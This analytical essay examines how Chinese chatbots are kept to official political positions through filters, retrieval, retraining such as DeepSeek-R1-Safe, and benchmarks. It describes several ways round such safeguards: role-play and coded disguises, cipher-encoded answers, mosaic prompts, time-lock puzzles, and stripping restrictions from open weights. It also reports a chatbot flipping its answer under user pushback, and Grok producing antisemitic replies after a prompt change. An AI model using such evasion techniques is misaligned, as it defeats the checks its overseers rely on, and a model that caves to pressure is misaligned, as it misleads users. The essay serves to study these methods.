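If a model departs from the official position, a filter may still catch it. Keyword filters are fast, predictable and good at blocking known names or slogans. But they can't stop a user who describes a person without naming them, and they also block harmless sentences that contain a banned word. Classifiers handle paraphrase better, but their mistakes are harder to predict.

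Replies are also hard to check because users expect to see them as the model writes them. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes two ways to check a reply in pieces. The filter can examine each new batch of characters on its own or use a sliding window that overlaps with earlier text. In one Alibaba Cloud question-answering service, the optional filter checks the question first and then every ten characters of the reply. A filter can spot a name in ten characters, but it often can't tell whether the sentence is repeating a claim or rebutting it.

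Even a perfect filter would only keep forbidden answers from the user. It couldn't write the official one.

Retrieval comes closer to doing that. The provider keeps a collection of approved documents, searches it for passages related to the question, and tells the model to base its answer on them. Qi, Xu and Wei (2025) combined this method with a classifier that sorts questions into four levels of risk. The classifier caught 99.3% of risky questions, and the system's components got a perfect safety score on the researchers' own set of high-risk questions.

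The 99.3% figure does not account for false alarms. Suppose one question in 100 is risky and a classifier this sensitive also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 questions, it would flag 99 risky ones and 198 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong.

Some requests also have no approved text for the model to use. A ministry's statement on Taiwan will cover the usual questions about Taiwan's status, but probably not a request for a short story about a family divided by the strait. The model then relies on what it learned in training. Even when approved text exists, the model may misread it or add something from its training, so the provider still has to check the answer.

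### Knowing the official answer

Exam scores are a poor guide to how well any of this works. Chinese developers often report scores on two sets of multiple-choice questions, C-Eval and CMMLU, which university researchers assembled largely from real Chinese exams. Most questions test subjects such as literature, medicine and traffic rules, but Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project, found that both sets also cover the Party's political theory. C-Eval has a section on "Ideological and Moral Cultivation", a compulsory university subject that includes Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought.

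One question asks for the only source of Hong Kong's high degree of autonomy. The correct answer is authorisation by the central government, which Beijing has emphasised since 2014. Another question, from a mock civil service exam in Hebei province, presents an argument that Taiwanese people aren't Chinese because the People's Republic doesn't govern them, and asks which piece of reasoning exposes the flaw.

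The argument in the Hebei question is a logical fallacy, so a model can answer correctly without taking a position on Taiwan. The Hong Kong question requires knowing the official view, but a foreign student could learn that for a test without agreeing with it. C-Eval's own report says ChatGPT scored higher on Party ideology than a model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu, which doesn't show that ChatGPT followed the Party line more closely in conversation.

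A model can give the official position more easily in a multiple-choice test than in a conversation. A multiple-choice question includes the approved wording, is clearly part of a test, and ends after a one-letter answer. In a conversation, the model has to choose the facts, emphasis and wording itself, then defend them when the user objects. It may have to do this in a poem, a translation or code.

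Companies can also train on the questions. China Media Project cites a claim on a Chinese forum that C-Eval is easy to cheat on, and notes that neither benchmark is legally binding. The scores in the 80s or 90s that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have reported are therefore weak evidence of how their chatbots answer users.

### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University released a version of R1 that they had retrained to meet such demands. DeepSeek apparently played no part. The project's public page, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, describes the process. The team wrote safety examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". Each example included safe reasoning and a safe reply. The team trained R1 on these examples, used reinforcement learning to reward the behaviour it wanted, and then tested the result for safety and general ability.

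(*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, from March 2025, uses the name DeepSeek-R1-Safe for a different model.)

The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*, a Reuters story, gives Huawei's results.

| Test | Result |
|---|---:|
| Plain harmful or sensitive requests | Nearly 100% success |
| Requests disguised by role play, invented scenarios or code | 40% success |
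| Overall | 83% success |
| Loss of general ability compared with R1 | Less than 1% |

The retrained model recognised nearly 100% of forbidden requests in their usual form, but only 40% of the same kind of request in disguise. Researchers have found the same weakness in other Chinese models by rewording questions that the models had refused.

The 83% depends heavily on the mix of plain and disguised requests. If it is a simple average over all the requests, about 72% were plain and the rest disguised. With equal numbers of each, the same model would have scored 70%. Huawei reported that R1-Safe beat the original R1 and a large Qwen model by 8% to 15% on this overall measure. That lead could also change with the mix.

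Huawei's "nearly 100 percent" figure covers toxic speech and incitement to crime as well as politically sensitive content, though headlines about the project stressed politics. Jackson (2025) puts the number of threat types at 14 in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*. A model could do well on the average across these types and still be weaker on politics.

The small loss of ability may also be an underestimate. Jackson reports that the comparison used tests of knowledge, mathematical reasoning and writing about hypothetical situations. These tests might not detect that a model had started refusing ordinary questions about Chinese history, which is the kind of damage that political training seems most likely to do.

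### How small errors add up

Three short calculations show why a success rate that sounds high may not be enough.

The first concerns China's two refusal tests, which require a model to refuse at least 95% of one bank and at most 5% of the other. Suppose the model gives every question a sensitivity score and refuses those above a cut-off. Suppose also that the scores in each bank follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same standard deviation σ. To refuse 95% of the first bank, the cut-off has to be at least 1.645σ below that bank's average. To refuse no more than 5% of the second, it has to be at least 1.645σ above the second bank's average. The two averages must therefore be at least this far apart:

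1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

That gap is large enough that a random question from the refusal bank would score higher than a random question from the other bank 99% of the time. If the averages were only 2σ apart, a model that refused 95% of the forbidden questions would also refuse about 36% of the permitted ones.

A company can widen the gap between its two question banks by filling the one the model must refuse with extreme questions and the one it must answer with bland ones. But users also ask questions that fall between the two, such as a plain question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. If the company moves the cut-off so that the model refuses this question, the model will also refuse more history questions that it should answer.

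The second calculation concerns conversations. If each reply has a 95% chance of conforming to the official position, independently of the others, the chance that ten replies all conform is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So about 40% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one departure. To reduce that share to 5%, about 99.5% of replies would need to conform.

Real replies aren't independent, so if the failures cluster in a few conversations, more than 60% of conversations could have none. A persistent user can also push the failure rate well above 5% by following up on whichever answer sounded least certain.

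The third calculation concerns filters. Suppose that a model gives a forbidden answer to 5% of sensitive questions, and that its filter catches 90% of forbidden answers in testing. If the two make their mistakes independently, the share that reaches the user is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

Using several layers is attractive because few prohibited answers get through if the layers fail independently. If a model gives a prohibited answer to 5% of prompts and a filter misses 10% of those answers, only 0.5% get through. But a role play or a coded message that fools the model may also fool the filter. If the filter catches only half of the answers that slip past the model, 2.5% get through, five times as many. A company that tests its model and its filter separately and multiplies their failure rates will underestimate how many prohibited answers get through.

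### The limits of filtering by meaning

Some researchers argue that no filter can close these gaps completely. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made an early version of this argument in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They were mainly worried about malware and other dangerous output, but their reasoning applies to any rule about what a text means.

Glukhov and colleagues base their first point on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as acting as a virus. If a user gives a chatbot a program to run, a filter may therefore be unable to predict what the program will write. The theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't technically cover real ones.

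Their second argument does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a user tells the model to shift every letter of its answer three places along the alphabet. The coded answer looks like nonsense, but the user can decode it, so it ought to be just as forbidden as the original. Now suppose the filter has no information about which codes a user might have. Any harmless-looking text could be a forbidden one in some code, so to treat a text and its coded versions alike, the filter would have to allow everything or block everything.

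The proof assumes that the model can apply whatever code the user describes. The paper notes that models in 2023 often made mistakes with such instructions. Models have become much more capable since, which makes the assumption more realistic.

Even without a code, a user may be able to get restricted information by asking for harmless pieces in separate conversations and putting them together afterwards. The paper calls this a mosaic prompt. Someone curious about a banned protest could ask about traffic in the city that week, then the mayor's resignation, then changes to the law on assembly.

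The one sure way to hold a chatbot to an official position is to let it send only texts that somebody has approved in advance. A regulator could check every text. But users would then have a searchable list of official statements, which Glukhov and colleagues say makes the model much less useful.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) later made the argument more precise in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They studied filters that run much faster than the model they guard, as a practical filter on questions must. They used time-lock puzzles, which are coded messages that nobody can open without a certain amount of computing. A user hides the forbidden request in a puzzle, which the model has time to solve, but the filter can't tell that the message contains a puzzle. They also showed that checking the replies can fail, in some settings even if the filter has more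 computing time than the model.

These results concern the worst case. The proofs use models built to make the trick work, and Ball and colleagues accept that such models are contrived. The theorems mean that a good score on a test set can't guarantee that a filter will stop a clever user, though they don't imply that an ordinary filter will miss an ordinary question about Tiananmen Square.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside the model. A government could conclude the same about official positions and ask for more post-training and less filtering. In a later paper, Ball and Hackemann warn that the techniques that make a model reliably safe can also make it reliably obedient to a censor.

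### When the position, the language or the model changes

Official positions can change, though the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. When a minister falls from favour, a previously correct answer becomes wrong. The standard's weekly keyword updates can help keep a filter current, but a phone that stays offline keeps its old keyword list.

Changing the model itself takes longer. One possible shortcut is knowledge editing, which alters a model's output for particular inputs without retraining it. *Safety Analysis of Large Model Content Generation Based on Knowledge Editing* found that editing could correct unsafe behaviour, but that the edited models wrote less fluently. If each edit made the writing a little worse, knowledge editing would be a poor way to update a chatbot every week.

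Rewriting the system prompt is much quicker, though a small change can have large effects. Ball and Hackemann report that updates to the Grok chatbot in 2025, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", led to antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The replies caused a scandal for the company, which had wanted to change the chatbot's political tone.

Every extra language adds work. VC-LLM's English scores show that a model can learn a position in one language and barely express it in another until the developer adds examples in both. A large company can manage two languages, but if its chatbot supports 30, the standard requires question banks in all of them. The company also needs staff who can tell whether an answer in Swahili, for example, is correct.

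In a long conversation, the user can push back. When Yu asked the downloadable version of Baichuan whether China has "rule of law" or "rule by law", it answered "rule of law". She asked whether it was sure, and it apologised and switched to "rule by law". A model trained to be agreeable will often change its answer like this. Training it to stand firm on politics but still accept corrections to its arithmetic is harder.

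Web search gives a model text that nobody at the company has read. Yang, Zheng and colleagues write in *ShieldRAG* that open sources such as websites inevitably contain biased or harmful content, which can affect a model's answers. A censor would also consider an accurate foreign news report harmful. A provider can limit searches to approved sites, but its chatbot will then have less information about the world than competing chatbots.

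Open-weight models are the hardest to control because the developer can't recall or update downloaded copies. Further training can also weaken restrictions built into the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges this for safety protections, and Interpretic's modified Qwen shows that political restrictions can be removed too. R1-Safe is open-weight, but it needs at least eight Huawei servers, so most hobbyists can't run it.

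A model offered under one name could give different accounts of Chinese history depending on which company hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to several models. R1's answers differed consistently from those of a mostly Western comparison group, but those of the R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about American politics, the two versions of R1 were almost indistinguishable. Amazon may have used different settings, instructions or weights.

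### Whether partial control is enough

These difficulties matter most if a government wants perfect control, which it may not need. Most people ask a question once and move on if they get a refusal or a smooth official answer. A restriction that stops nine in ten users from reading about a banned protest could be a success for the censor, even if the tenth gets around it with a role play.

Ball and Hackemann compare the tricks that get round a model's restrictions to VPNs, which let people in repressive countries reach blocked websites. VPNs have not made China's blocks pointless, because using one takes effort, some knowledge and a willingness to take risks. Ball and Hackemann also note that a government has other tools, such as keeping foreign models out of the country, as China does. A user who can't easily switch to ChatGPT has more reason to accept the local chatbot's answer.

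Parts of the Chinese standard fit this view. Its pass marks allow some mistakes, and its rule on suspending persistent users strongly discourages them from rewording a question ten times, though it doesn't make filters more accurate. Yu concluded as early as 2024 that China had found a "functional balance" between controlling content and keeping its chatbots useful.

The argument is persuasive for casual users but weaker for companies. Companies are responsible for every illegal reply, so they have good reason to keep tightening their filters long after most users have given up.

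Partial control also works less well abroad, where users can switch to another chatbot or download a modified copy. An official answer that reads like any other may be more effective there than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere.

How much control is enough depends on what users do after a refusal. The companies could use their logs to count how many users reword the question, how many of those get an answer, and how many leave.
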